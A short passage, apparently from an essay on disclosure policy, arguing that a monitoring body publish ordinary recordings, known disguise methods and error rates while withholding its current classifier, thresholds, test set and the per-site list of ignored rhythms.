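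On balance, a monitor should publish ordinary recordings, known methods of disguise and measured error rates, so that others can improve the methods and check its figures. It should withhold its current classifier, thresholds and test set, and the list of rhythms it ignores at each site. When it replaces a test set, it can remove anything a supplier provided in confidence and publish the rest for researchers to use in fitting the next classifier.
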